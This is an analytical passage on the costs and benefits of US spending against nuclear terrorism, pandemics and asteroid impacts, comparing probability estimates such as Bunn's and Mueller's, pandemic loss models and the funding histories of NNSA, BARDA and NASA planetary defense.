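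The weapons account is more than eight times as large as the nonproliferation account in 2026, and a separate law passed in 2025 gave the weapons account another $3.9 billion, mostly for use in 2026. The increase NNSA requested for weapons in 2027 is about three times the nonproliferation budget. The weapons account also includes $1.25 billion in 2026 for protecting NNSA's own sites, more than fourteen times the sum for guarding material and plants abroad. Baker and Cutler's figure comes to at least $3 billion a year for Russia alone, in 2001 dollars, which is more than NNSA now has for nonproliferation worldwide.

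### Bunn's estimate

Whether these sums are too small depends on how likely a terrorist bomb is. Bunn's model breaks the question into steps and gives each an illustrative probability. It starts with two groups in the world that are capable of trying, each with a 30% chance of making a serious attempt to get a weapon or material in any year. This gives 0.6 attempts a year. Each attempt takes one of four routes:

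| Route | Chance the group chooses it | Chance it then succeeds | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders rob a site | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Insiders steal the material | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Purchase on the black market | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| A government supplies it | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| All routes | 100% | | 20% |

The group then has a 40% chance of turning what it has into a working bomb and a 70% chance of delivering and detonating it. The chance that an attempt ends in a nuclear explosion is therefore:

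0.20 × 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.056, or 5.6%

With 0.6 attempts a year, the yearly probability is 1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6, or about 3.4%. Over ten years it is 1 − (1 − 0.034)^10, or 29%.

This happens to match the average in Senator Lugar's 2005 survey, in which 85 security experts put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 29.2%, according to CBS News. The question was not limited to attacks by terrorists. Some public estimates were much higher. A specialist writing on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2007) objected to an estimate of 20% a year, which would make an attack almost 90% likely within a decade, and thought the true figure was about ten times lower.

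Bunn invited readers to replace the inputs behind the 29% figure with their own, and did not present it as a measurement. Halving both the chance of getting the material and the chance of turning it into a working bomb reduces the ten-year figure to 8%. The number of attempts is also uncertain. Bunn counted three to six known attempts in the previous fifteen years, or 0.2 to 0.4 a year, and assumed that others had gone undetected. Using only the known attempts gives a probability of 11% to 21% per decade.

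### Mueller's chain of hurdles

John Mueller, who used break-even tests to find that most homeland security spending was unjustified, thinks a terrorist bomb is far less likely than this. In a talk reported in Reason's *Who's Still Afraid of Osama?*, he called the likelihood "vanishingly small". His book *Atomic Obsession* (2009) gives the full argument. Building on work by the security analyst Michael Levi, Mueller listed twenty things that would have to go right for a plot to succeed.

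A plot to build and detonate a nuclear bomb from stolen material fails if any step fails. The plotters must find a poorly guarded source and corrupt insiders who will not betray them. They must get the material out and carry it across borders while several governments hunt for it. They need a workshop and skilled, loyal scientists and machinists who can work for months without attracting notice. Their untested design has to be right. Then they must move a heavy device to the target and set it off.

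Mueller multiplied the plotters' odds of clearing each of the twenty hurdles. If they have an even chance at each, they succeed about once in a million attempts (0.5^20). If the chance at each is one in three, which he considers more realistic, they succeed about once in 3.5 billion attempts.

### Why the two estimates differ so much

The number of attempts explains little of the gap. If Bunn's figure of 0.6 attempts a year were ten times too high, correcting it would lower the probability only about tenfold, but the two men's estimates of success per attempt differ by a factor of at least 50,000 and perhaps 200 million. Nearly all of that difference comes from the number of hurdles and the odds at each, because modest disagreements about single hurdles compound over many of them. If there were twenty equal hurdles, Bunn's 5.6% chance of success would imply an 87% chance of clearing each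 one. At 80% the plotters would succeed once in 87 attempts, and at 70% once in about 1,250.

Multiplying the chances also assumes that the hurdles are independent, which is the weakest part of Mueller's calculation. A group that can bribe guards and smuggle uranium across three borders is probably good at the other tasks too. Suppose 99 attempts in 100 come from groups with a 50% chance at each hurdle, and one comes from a group with a 90% chance. The average chance of success is then about one in 800, over a thousand times higher than if every group had a 50% chance at each hurdle. Plotters can also try again after some failures, for example by replacing a machinist who quits. Mueller's figures illustrate well how hard the task is, but one in 3.5 billion is too unreliable to use as a probability.

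Bunn's inputs seem high compared with what has happened. He gave a black-market purchase a 20% chance of success, while acknowledging that no known case of stolen material seemed to involve a real buyer. He added that competent thieves may be the ones who never get caught. He also knew of no confirmed terrorist attack on a site that was clearly meant to steal nuclear material. Al-Qaeda did try to buy some. The Heritage Foundation's *Preventing a Nightmare Scenario* recounts a defector's testimony that the group sent him in 1994 to buy what was apparently highly enriched uranium from a South African source. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, also looked for nuclear material on the black market, but neither group is known to have obtained any.

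Bunn published the model twenty years ago. If his inputs had stayed correct since then, there would have been about a 50% chance of no nuclear attack, so the absence of one is weak evidence against them. But there would have been only a 7% chance that no group obtained a weapon or the material for one, and there is no public evidence that any group did. This suggests that his inputs were too high from the start, or became too high as security improved and al-Qaeda weakened, though it does not justify a probability anywhere near as low as one in a million.

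### The size of the loss

*Considering the Effects of a Catastrophic Terrorist Attack* (2006), a study by the research organisation RAND for the Department of Homeland Security, examines a scenario in which terrorists ship a nuclear bomb to the port of Long Beach, California, and explode it there. In the scenario, about 60,000 people die at once or soon afterwards, and another 150,000 are exposed to dangerous radiation. RAND also ran exercises in which officials and business leaders had to decide what to do next, including how to evacuate the region and when to reopen the country's other ports.

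RAND estimated that the early costs could exceed $1 trillion. Valuing 60,000 deaths at the health department's figure of $14.1 million each adds about $850 billion, although some of this may overlap with costs already in RAND's estimate. Bunn used $4 trillion, to include some of the economic and political damage in the rest of the world. A range of $1 trillion to $4 trillion is useful, and the fourfold difference matters little compared with the disagreement about probability.

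The table applies both losses to five possible probabilities. The last two rows combine Mueller's odds with Bunn's 0.6 attempts a year, which Mueller would probably consider too many.

| Assumption | Yearly probability | Expected loss per year at $1 trillion | Expected loss per year at $4 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunn's inputs | 3.4% | $34 billion | $136 billion |
| Bunn's inputs, with two success rates halved | 0.84% | $8.4 billion | $34 billion |
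| 1% chance per decade | 0.1% | $1 billion | $4 billion |
| Twenty hurdles, each with a 1-in-2 chance | 1 in 1.7 million | $570,000 | $2.3 million |
| Twenty hurdles, each with a 1-in-3 chance | 1 in 5.8 billion | $170 | $690 |

Bunn's probability covers an explosion anywhere in the world. An analyst who counted only American losses, as the White House budget office prefers, would have to use a lower probability.

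### What this implies for the budget

Bunn also used the model to test policies. In one example, better security halves the chance that a theft succeeds, cuts the chance of a black-market purchase by 40% and discourages a fifth of attempts. The ten-year probability of an attack falls from 29% to 14%. If an attack would cost $4 trillion, that reduction would be worth about $76 billion a year, roughly 170 times what Congress appropriated in 2026 for guarding, removal, conversion and smuggling detection combined.

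In another example, police and intelligence work eliminates a fifth of the groups and lowers the remaining groups' chance of success by 40%. Bunn put the result at 9.4%, which would make this the better policy, but his published calculation applies the 40% cut twice. Applying it once gives 15%, so the two policies are almost equally effective.

Few people would now accept a starting point of 29%, so a break-even test is more useful. If the $448 million for those four activities halved the risk, it would pay for itself as long as, without it, a $4 trillion attack would happen at least once every 4,500 years, or a $1 trillion attack at least once every 1,100 years. A 1% chance per decade is about one attack every 1,000 years, so at that risk the spending would pay for itself with either loss.

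A single year's spending probably removes less than half of the risk, however. Reactors that engineers converted in 2010 will stay converted whatever Congress does, so the current budget removes only the risk that would return or remain without it. If that is 5% of the total, the break-even point rises to one $4 trillion attack every 450 years, or about 2% a decade. The lowered version of Bunn's estimate, 8% a decade, is still well above that point, but it would be slightly too low to justify the spending if an attack cost $1 trillion. A probability of 1% a decade would be too low in both cases. If Mueller's odds are right, the risk of terrorism could not justify spending of this size, though the larger nonproliferation account would still have other purposes, such as watching for secret weapons programmes in Iran and elsewhere.

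On balance, the money for protecting and removing nuclear material looks well spent. The amount is small, it addresses one of the few kinds of terrorist attack that could cause trillions of dollars of damage, and its benefits exceed its costs under a fairly wide range of plausible assumptions. The case for spending several times as much is weaker, because it requires that enough unprotected sites remain that the United States can still pay to secure.

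### What the programmes have achieved

By the end of fiscal 2025, the Energy Department had converted or confirmed the shutdown of 111 research reactors and isotope plants that used highly enriched uranium. More than thirty countries have given up all, or all but traces, of their highly enriched uranium. Norway could follow, since the department plans to send mobile equipment there in fiscal 2027 to blend down its remaining stock. Foreign police and border guards equipped by the anti-smuggling programme have seized hundreds of kilograms of nuclear material, but this total may include ordinary uranium that can't be used in a bomb.

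Counting sites and countries is more informative than counting kilograms. Bunn pointed out that a site with material for a thousand bombs is hardly more dangerous than one with material for ten, because thieves need only enough for one. They are also likely to choose the site with the weakest security. For 2027 the department expects to remove or confirm the disposal of only 15 kilograms of weapons-usable material, which may be less than one bomb's worth but would still be valuable if it emptied a badly guarded building.

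None of these counts measures how much the probability of an attack has fallen, and the benefit of each new project may be shrinking. The countries that gave up their material were mostly willing to do so, and many had only a reactor or two. Other governments may do too little because they expect any bomb to explode in someone else's country, or because they think thieves will find an easier target abroad. Bunn thought a site in Pakistan would need much more expensive protection than the same kind of site in Canada, because terrorists can operate more freely in Pakistan. Russia has the world's largest stock of highly enriched uranium, and American specialists have had almost no access to its sites since 2014.

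## Pandemic preparedness

Pandemics have happened many times, so analysts can start from a historical record when they estimate the risk, whereas estimates for nuclear terrorism depend on guesses about plots that nobody has ever completed. Estimates of the yearly loss from pandemics still differ several-fold, but even the lowest is far larger than what governments spend on preparation.

### Three estimates of the expected loss

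In *Pandemic risk*, Fan, Jamison and Summers (2017) estimated the expected loss from influenza pandemics at about $500 billion a year worldwide (in 2013 dollars), or 0.6% of global income. Like insurers, they estimated the probability, for each level of severity, that a pandemic at least that severe would occur in a given year.

Six influenza pandemics since the 1700s each killed between 0.03% and 0.08% of the world's population, equivalent to 2 to 6 million people in 2017. The 1918 pandemic was much worse, killing at least 20 million people that year, or 1.1% of the world's population. The true number was probably far higher, since 14 million died in India alone, which had only 18% of the world's people. In one model made for insurers, the yearly chance of another pandemic on that scale is 0.5% to 1%. One estimate based on such data is that pandemics kill an average of 720,000 people a year,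 with most of the deaths occurring in rare, severe pandemics.

Lost income accounts for about $80 billion of the $500 billion. The rest is the value of the lives lost, or roughly $600,000 per death. This is lower than the roughly $14 million American agencies use because Fan and colleagues adjusted the value for income and age, and most of the deaths would be in poorer countries. Lower-middle-income countries would suffer 390,000 deaths a year and lose the equivalent of 1.6% of their income, while high-income countries would suffer 28,000 deaths and lose 0.3%.

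The United States has a little over a quarter of the people in high-income countries, so its share of the expected deaths would be roughly 7,500 a year. At the health department's central value of $14.1 million per death, the loss would be about $106 billion a year, not counting economic damage.

Diseases other than influenza can also cause pandemics. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021), Marani, Katul and colleagues assembled records of 395 epidemics of many diseases between 1600 and 1945. They measured each epidemic's intensity as the number of deaths per thousand people in the world per year, and found that among large epidemics, doubling the intensity lowers the probability by only about 39%. They then used the number of epidemics between 2000 and 2019 to estimate how often one starts today.

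Marani and colleagues estimate that a pandemic as intense as Covid comes about once in 129 years, and one as intense as that of 1918 about once in 877 years. They originally gave 59 and 400 years, but their computer code had contained an error, according to the notes to their data, *A Global Epidemics Dataset (1500-2020)* (2021). The journal published the *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* in March 2023.

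The correction matters because people still quote the old results. The best known is a 38% chance of experiencing a pandemic "similar to COVID-19", which is still in the summary box of the corrected article. That figure is for a pandemic eight times as intense as Covid, roughly what Covid might have been in some countries without lockdowns and contact tracing. The corrected chance of a pandemic that intense is 17% over a hundred years. For a pandemic as intense as Covid actually was, a rate of once in 129 years implies a 54% chance over the same period.

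In *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023) combined the corrected frequencies with estimates of the harm. They valued each death at $1.3 million, a global average, and added lost output and the future earnings that children lose when schools close. They estimated the total harm at $712 billion a year in 2021 dollars, 73% of it from deaths.

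The $712 billion figure is higher than the loss expected in any of the next several years. Glennerster and her co-authors assumed that losses would grow by 1.6% a year along with incomes, and $712 billion is the constant yearly sum equivalent to that growing stream. The expected loss in the first year is $427 billion, including about 240,000 deaths. Because losses are assumed to grow, lowering the discount rate from 4% to 2% triples the constant yearly sum to $2.1 trillion, even though pandemics become no more frequent or deadly.

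Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues estimated a much higher number of deaths by simulating tens of thousands of possible pandemics. *Global health 2050* describes their model, which uses historical and biological data to represent how diseases pass from animals to people and then spread. In the simulations, respiratory pandemics killed an average of 2.5 million people a year, and Ebola and similar fevers killed another 26,000. *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics*, a later review by Glennerster, Che and colleagues, reports that the model produces a pandemic at least as intense as Covid every 50 years or less.

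| Estimate | Threats covered | Expected deaths per year | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glennerster and colleagues | Epidemics of all kinds | about 240,000 | $427 billion at first (2021 dollars) |
| Fan and colleagues | Influenza pandemics | 720,000 | $500 billion (2013 dollars) |
| Madhav and colleagues | Respiratory pandemics | 2.5 million | about $3.3 trillion for deaths alone, at $1.3 million each |

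The estimate that covers the most diseases gives the lowest number of deaths, so the differences must come from the methods. Glennerster's team relied on two decades in which few epidemics started by historical standards. They also assumed that no pandemic could be more intense than the highest credible estimate for 1918. Removing that limit raises their total from $712 billion to $1.5 trillion. They set the limit to be cautious, and used recent decades to reflect current conditions. They argue that longer records may overstate losses by giving too little weight to progress against disease.

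### Engineered pathogens

All three estimates are for natural outbreaks. Someone could modify a virus to be both deadlier and more contagious than natural ones usually are, and no historical case exists from which to estimate how often that might happen.

Engineered pandemics could add a lot or very little to expected loss. Toby Ord puts the chance that one will destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects at about 1 in 30 over the next hundred years. If such a pandemic killed everyone, the average would be 2.7 million deaths a year, slightly more than Madhav's figure for natural respiratory pandemics and eleven times the number implied by Glennerster's. If Ord's probability is a hundred times too high, the average would be 27,000 deaths a year, which hardly changes the total. Smaller engineered outbreaks would add to either number.

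Governments can pay for measures that work against both natural and deliberate outbreaks, such as better masks and faster vaccine production, without first settling how likely each kind is. That question matters more for measures that only address deliberate misuse, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA.

### The value of standing vaccine capacity

After Covid was discovered, manufacturers took about two years to make enough vaccine to immunise 70% of the world's people. Most of the delay came after regulators had approved the first vaccines, while factories expanded production. Glennerster and colleagues therefore asked how much it would be worth to build the factories in advance.

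The proposed programme would add capacity to make 24 billion courses of vaccine a year, about three for every person in the world, because much of the capacity would turn out to be for the wrong vaccine. A third would be for mRNA vaccines, which give the body genetic instructions for making a piece of the virus, and would cost $1.50 for each course of yearly capacity. The rest would be for older methods at $3.00. The initial cost would be $60 billion. Equipment wears out at 8% a year, which would add about $5 billion annually. The owners could recover 70% of the cost by renting the factories out for routine vaccines between pandemics.

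When a pandemic begins, factories start producing several candidate vaccines before trials finish. There is an 80% chance that at least one vaccine works. If vaccines of a given type succeed, 30% of that type's capacity is already making them when regulators approve them. Another 40% can switch to making them, which takes two months for mRNA vaccines and six for older methods. The remaining 30% is unusable. Vaccines can prevent at most half of the harm, a limit that accounts for better treatments and for people who refuse vaccination.

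Glennerster's team compared the programme with an alternative in which governments wait for the next serious pandemic and then build as much vaccine capacity as they can, at higher prices. The figures below are in billions of 2021 dollars, discounted to the present, and cover only the period up to the end of that pandemic.

| | Capacity built in advance | Capacity built during the pandemic | Difference |
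|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 785 | 246 | 539 |
| Costs, after rental income | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| Net benefit | 735 | 231 | 504 |

Building early lets the vaccination campaign finish about seven months sooner, and the extra benefits are about fifteen times the extra costs. But the programme prevents only about 6% more of the expected harm from the next serious pandemic, which is estimated at $8.4 trillion.

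The paper also models programmes of different sizes, so the marginal benefit can be estimated. The first $30 billion of initial spending yields a net gain of $303 billion, or about $10 per dollar. The next $30 billion adds $201 billion, or nearly $7 per dollar, and a further $53 billion adds another $201 billion, or nearly $4 per dollar. Returns fall as the programme grows, but if the model is right, even the last $53 billion is easily worth its cost.

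The result holds even with large errors in the model's assumptions. Waiting would become the better choice only if pandemics were twenty times rarer than the model assumes, with one as severe as Covid about every 2,100 years. Most of the published tests change one assumption at a time, and several could be wrong together. But by rough multiplication, there would still be a gain of over $100 billion if pandemics were half as frequent, vaccines could prevent only 30% of the harm, and only 20% of the capacity were immediately useful.

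Factories kept idle may not work when governments need them. Before Covid, the United States paid Emergent BioSolutions to keep capacity in reserve, but contamination at the company's plant later spoiled some of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. Glennerster's team suggest having reserve plants make other vaccines in normal times, so that staff stay in practice and faults show up.

Companies have little reason to build vaccine manufacturing capacity on their own. Covid vaccines sold for between $6 and $40, while capacity to make one course a year was worth about $5,800 to society in early 2021. Political pressure keeps prices low in an emergency, and a fixed price per dose gives companies no reward for delivering sooner.

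Governments face a weaker form of the same problem. A country that builds vaccine capacity in advance competes less for scarce supplies during the pandemic and can later make vaccines for others, so its neighbours benefit without paying. A rich country would still benefit from acting alone. The United States would gain a net $61 billion, or $183 per person. An American programme sized in proportion to population would cost about $2.5 billion at the start and $200 million a year. The calculation uses worldwide averages for losses from deaths, so the gain would probably be larger with an American value for each life.

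Developing vaccines faster would add to the benefit. In 2021 Britain launched the 100 Days Mission, an international goal to have a vaccine ready for initial authorisation and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of recognising a dangerous pathogen. *Realising the 100 Days Mission* (2026), by CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccine development, cites modelling suggesting that meeting this goal for Covid would have prevented more than 8.3 million deaths and $1.4 trillion in lost productivity.

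### Surges and declines in American funding

American spending on preparedness has mostly come in bursts. In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people and made seventeen others ill. Congress responded with emergency money for public health, and in 2002 the health department distributed about $1 billion to states and cities to prepare for biological attacks.

Project BioShield was an attempt to make some of the funding last. Drug companies had no commercial reason to develop treatments for anthrax or smallpox, since the government would be almost the only buyer and might lose interest. Congress therefore appropriated $5.6 billion in advance, for fiscal 2004 to 2013, to a reserve fund for buying such products. It set the rules in the Project BioShield Act of 2004. This was meant to convince companies that the government would still have money when their products were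 ready.

Project BioShield, the US government's ten-year fund for buying medical countermeasures, worked only in part. Its largest early contract promised a small company called VaxGen $877.5 million for a new anthrax vaccine, payable on delivery, but the government cancelled it in 2006 after VaxGen missed a deadline. Congress then created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) to support products during the costly stage between the laboratory and the finished drug, and later moved some of the fund to BARDA and other uses. When the ten years ended, Congress authorized $2.8 billion for the next five but went back to appropriating the money year by year, starting with $255 million for fiscal 2014, so companies could no longer count on it several years ahead.

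Outbreaks brought much larger sums. The table gives emergency money in billions of dollars at the prices of each year.

| Outbreak | Requested by the president | Appropriated by Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Bird flu, 2005–2006 | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| Ebola, 2014 | 6.2 | 5.4 |
| Zika, 2016 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Covid, first law, March 2020 | 2.5 | 8.3 |

The bird flu money was unusual because it came before any pandemic had begun. A strain of influenza had killed about half of the people known to have caught it, mostly in Asia, and the Bush administration wanted vaccine factories and stocks of antiviral drugs in case it began to spread easily between people. The Zika money took more than seven months to arrive. While Congress argued, officials moved leftover money meant for recovery from Ebola to the Zika response.

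Routine preparedness grants shrank between emergencies. The main federal grant for state preparedness fell from about $940 million in fiscal 2002 to about $675 million in fiscal 2020, a cut of roughly half after inflation. Grants for hospitals fell from about $515 million in fiscal 2004 to $276 million. These grants pay for laboratories, planning and trained staff, which a state can't easily acquire during an outbreak. Covid then led Congress to approve about $4.6 trillion in relief, most of it to support households, businesses and local governments rather than to control the disease.

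### The plans of 2021 and 2022

In September 2021 the White House published a plan to spend $65.3 billion over seven to ten years preparing for the next pandemic. The largest share, $24.2 billion, would go to vaccines. The plan aimed to have an effective vaccine within 100 days, enough doses for every American within 130, and enough for the world within 200. Eric Lander, the president's science adviser, compared the plan to the Apollo programme.

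The administration wanted Congress to provide the first $15 billion to $20 billion through Build Back Better, a large social spending bill. Democrats planned to pass the bill without Republican votes, which gave every Democratic senator a veto. As party leaders cut the bill to satisfy more cautious members, preparedness competed for money with child care, health insurance and climate policy. The version that the House passed in November 2021 included only a fraction of the preparedness money the administration had requested. In December, Senator Joe Manchin said he would not support the bill, citing inflation and the national debt. The smaller law that Democrats passed in August 2022 did not include the pandemic plan.

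President Biden made a larger request in March 2022, when his budget for fiscal 2023 asked for $88.2 billion over five years, with $81.7 billion for the health department and the rest for work abroad. The funding would have been mandatory, so it would not have needed a new appropriation each year. This might have protected the programme from the declines that followed earlier surges. Congress never passed the law needed to create the funding.

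The timing was poor because, in the same month, House leaders removed $15.6 billion for the existing pandemic from a government funding bill, after members of their own party objected to taking back relief money promised to the states. Republicans wanted an account of earlier Covid funds before they approved more. A compromise of $10 billion then stalled in the Senate in a dispute over border policy. Congress was unlikely to spend several times as much on a future disease when it would not pay for more Covid vaccines and treatments. In December 2022 it did pass the PREVENT Pandemics Act, which set up a White House office for preparedness and authorized various programmes, but provided far less than $88 billion.

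None of this was a judgement that the plan would cost more than it was worth, and a break-even test suggests that it would have been good value. The plan would have cost $65.3 billion over seven to ten years, or $6.5 billion to $9.3 billion a year. America's expected loss from influenza deaths alone is about $106 billion a year, so the plan would have broken even by removing 6% to 9% of that risk. Counting other diseases and economic damage would lower that threshold. Still, the health department might not have been able to spend so much money well, and the plan's deadlines were very ambitious.

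### Funding from 2025 to 2027

In August 2025 the health department began to wind down 22 BARDA mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, argued that these vaccines did not protect well against respiratory infections such as Covid and influenza, and the department turned to other types, including vaccines made from whole viruses. It had already cancelled a contract with Moderna for a bird flu vaccine.

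Glennerster and colleagues assumed in their model a 15% chance that only mRNA vaccines would work against the next pandemic virus. If a country gave up mRNA altogether, its chance of having any vaccine would therefore fall from 80% to 65%. Its remaining capacity would also cost twice as much and take longer to switch from one vaccine to another. The actual decision was narrower, since private companies and other governments continue to develop mRNA vaccines, but it withdrew public money from the technology that is probably easiest to adapt to an unfamiliar virus.

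Congress funded the health department for fiscal 2026 in Public Law 119-75. As with nuclear security, the stopgap law then kept spending at 2026 rates into early December. For fiscal 2027, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* recommends $209.9 billion in base discretionary money for the three departments and related agencies. Preparedness programs compete for this money with medical research, schools and job training. The only emergency funding listed in the bill's summary is $1 billion to help poorer households with energy bills.

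Progress has also slowed in other countries. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, which tracks progress towards the 100-day goal, warned in January 2026 that the world's readiness was becoming "increasingly fragile" (Pasteur Network, *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow*, 2026).

### The Pandemic Fund and Britain

Early detection of an outbreak is a global public good, and a poor country that pays for it gets only a small part of the benefit. In 2022 the World Bank set up the Pandemic Fund, which uses contributions from governments and foundations to help poorer countries improve disease surveillance, laboratories and training. The World Health Organization and the World Bank had estimated that international funding for preparedness was $10.5 billion a year too low. The fund's first round of grants, in 2023, totaled $338 million, about 3% of one year's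 shortfall, although recipients and other donors added their own money.

Britain had planned for a pandemic for years, but its official Covid inquiry concluded in July 2024 that it had prepared for the wrong one. The government's strategy dated from 2011 and was designed for influenza. It assumed that the disease would spread whatever the authorities did, so it included little on preventing transmission. Officials had rehearsed an influenza pandemic in 2016 but did not act on many of the lessons. The inquiry recommended a national exercise at least every three years and an independent body to check the government's plans. Its second main report, in November 2025, called the response in early 2020 "too little, too late".

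More money would not have corrected a mistaken assumption about the disease or made ministers act sooner. This supports a broader objection to preparedness spending, which is that countries with plenty of resources still failed.

### Whether money was the obstacle in 2020

In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index, a scorecard from American health security researchers, rated how well 195 countries could handle epidemics. The United States came first and Britain second. Both then had some of the highest death rates among rich countries in the first year of Covid, while New Zealand, ranked 35th, had about 25 Covid deaths in 2020.

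In a 2022 *Lancet* paper, the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators compared 177 countries and found the same pattern. Scores on the index did not predict which countries had fewer infections, or fewer deaths among those infected. Countries where people trusted the government and each other had fewer infections. Preparedness grants pay for laboratories and plans, but it is not obvious that government spending can build trust.

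Jorge Ledesma and colleagues replied in *BMJ Global Health* in 2023 that such comparisons can mislead. Poorly prepared countries failed to record many of their Covid deaths and tend to have young populations, so they appeared more successful than they were. When Ledesma's team used estimates of all excess deaths and adjusted for age, countries with higher scores did have lower death rates, though the United States remained a clear exception. Some of these researchers had helped create the index. Well-prepared countries also tend to be rich, so the correlation doesn't prove that preparedness saved lives. But the correction for unrecorded deaths is sensible, and it greatly weakens the earlier result.

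Vaccines provide better evidence that money can matter. According to the later review by Glennerster and colleagues, supply was the main barrier to rapid vaccination in most countries, and hesitancy was lower in poorer countries than in rich ones. Nine months after regulators approved the first vaccines, fewer than half of the world's people had received one, and in Africa fewer than 8% had. With foreign help, many poorer countries set up mobile clinics and other ways to deliver doses quickly, but manufacturers had not made enough doses.

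The objection is therefore strongest against general grants whose effect depends on how well leaders use them, and much weaker against factories that would relieve a known shortage. Even with factories, a government must choose to start production before the trials finish, and accept that it will probably waste much of the money.

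## Asteroid detection and deflection

Asteroids kill far fewer people on average than pandemics do, but scientists can measure the risk from asteroids much better. A near-Earth object is an asteroid or comet whose orbit brings it close to Earth's. Once astronomers have tracked one long enough, they can usually tell whether it will hit Earth in the next hundred years. With enough warning, a spacecraft could push it off course. NASA's budget for this work has grown about eightyfold since 2009, often for reasons that had little to do with the size of the danger.

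### How scientists calculate the risk

For objects of a given size, the calculation multiplies three quantities:

expected deaths per year = number of objects × yearly chance that each one hits the Earth × deaths per impact

Analysts do this for every size and add the results. Astronomers haven't found all the objects, so they estimate the total from how many new ones their telescopes find and how often they see known ones again. The National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) estimates that about 940 are wider than 1 kilometre. On average, each near-Earth object has about a 1.6 in a billion chance of hitting the Earth in any year, so one of the 940 should hit about once every 660,000 years. This is close to the council's rounded figure in the table below.

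| Diameter | Energy, in megatons of TNT | Average time between impacts | Scale of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 metres | 1 | 200 years | Explosion in the air |
| 50 metres | 10 | 2,000 years | Local |
| 140 metres | 300 | 30,000 years | Regional |
| 300 metres | 2,000 | 100,000 years | Continental |
| 1 kilometre | 100,000 | 700,000 years | Possibly global |
| 10 kilometres | 100 million | 100 million years | Mass extinction |

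Deaths per impact are much less certain. When analysts simulate impacts at random places on a world population map, about three-quarters kill nobody because the object lands in the ocean or on uninhabited land. Experts disagree about whether ocean impacts would cause deadly tsunamis or waves that break far offshore. They also don't know how large an object would have to be to cause a global catastrophe through fires and a colder climate. The council assumes in its model that a 1.5-kilometre asteroid would kill a tenth of humanity, but some research suggests that it would take one of 2 or 3 kilometres.

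On that assumption, the largest objects account for most of the risk even though they rarely hit. An impact that killed 700 million people once in 700,000 years would average 1,000 deaths a year, although almost every year would have none. The council estimated more than 1,000 deaths a year worldwide for the period before astronomers had catalogued the large asteroids, but by 2010 the estimate had fallen to 91.

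### Why finding asteroids lowers the estimate

That fall came from tracking asteroids, not from deflecting them. The council compared the search to looking both ways before crossing a street, which has no effect on the traffic. Until astronomers know an object's orbit, analysts have to treat it as a random member of the population. Once they know the orbit, they can nearly always rule out an impact in the next century and take the object out of the calculation. By 2010 astronomers had found about 85% of the objects wider than 1 kilometre, and none of those had a significant chance of hitting the Earth within a century.

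A government has to decide whether to pay for an asteroid search before anyone knows what it will find, even though a search that finds nothing dangerous will have saved nobody. If one of the undiscovered objects is on a collision course, finding it early may give engineers time to deflect it. The expected benefit of the search is therefore the expected deaths from the objects it will find, multiplied by the chance that a warning would prevent those deaths.

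The first asteroid search was very cheap. NASA spent $3 million to $5 million a year on it from 1998, or roughly $50 million by 2010, and the estimated risk fell by more than 900 deaths a year.

About half of the remaining 91 deaths came from large objects that astronomers had not yet found, and the other half from smaller ones. NASA later estimated that astronomers have found 93% of the large objects, and the charity evaluator GiveWell considers this estimate likely to be robust. That would roughly halve the remaining risk from large objects. Smaller objects are fainter and much more numerous. By April 2025 astronomers had found about 45% of those at least 140 metres wide, up from 24% in 2014, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025).

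Some of the risk will remain however much NASA spends on surveys. Comets that take more than 200 years to circle the Sun are too hard to catalogue, and astronomers might see one only months or a few years before it arrived. Objects around 50 metres wide often come into view only weeks or months before impact, which leaves time to evacuate people but not to deflect the object.

### How the budget grew

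In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020. The target came from a NASA team that in 2003 had weighed the costs of various searches against the harm they would prevent. NASA's *2017 Report of the NEO Science Definition Team* (2017) used a similar method. Few of the counterterrorism programmes were based on any such analysis. But Congress supplied no money for the new search, and NASA went on spending less than $4 million a year, less than its headquarters staff spent on travel. According to SpaceNews, a National Research Council committee concluded in 2009 that NASA could not meet the deadline, partly because Congress had appropriated no new funds.

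The table shows how NASA's planetary defense budget then changed, in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation. The figures up to 2019 come from *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2019). Casey Dreier is head of space policy at the Planetary Society, which campaigns for more spending on space exploration. The figure for 2024 and the request for 2026 come from NASA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary*.

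| Fiscal year | Requested by the president | Provided |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 2011 | 20.8 | 7.8 |
| 2012 | 20.4 | 20.4 |
| 2014 | 40.5 | 40.5 |
| 2017 | 50 | 60 |
| 2018 | 50 | 76 |
| 2019 | 150 | 157 |
| 2024 | – | 297 |
| 2026 | 304 | 300 for one telescope alone |

The case for searching for asteroids had not changed between 2005 and 2010, so Dreier looked for political causes of the increase in funding. One was the council's 2010 report, which set out what NASA could do with more money. Dreier thought a change in plans for human spaceflight mattered more. In 2009 a White House review judged NASA's programme to return people to the Moon unsustainable and suggested visiting an asteroid on the way to more distant places. In the next budget request, the White House cancelled the Moon programme and asked for five times as much money to look for asteroids, partly because they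 "may be destinations and resources" for exploration. NASA didn't receive the full increase until fiscal 2012.

The second jump followed the same pattern. In its fiscal 2014 budget request, NASA proposed moving a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon so that astronauts could study it. It first had to find a suitable one, so it asked to double its budget for asteroid searches.

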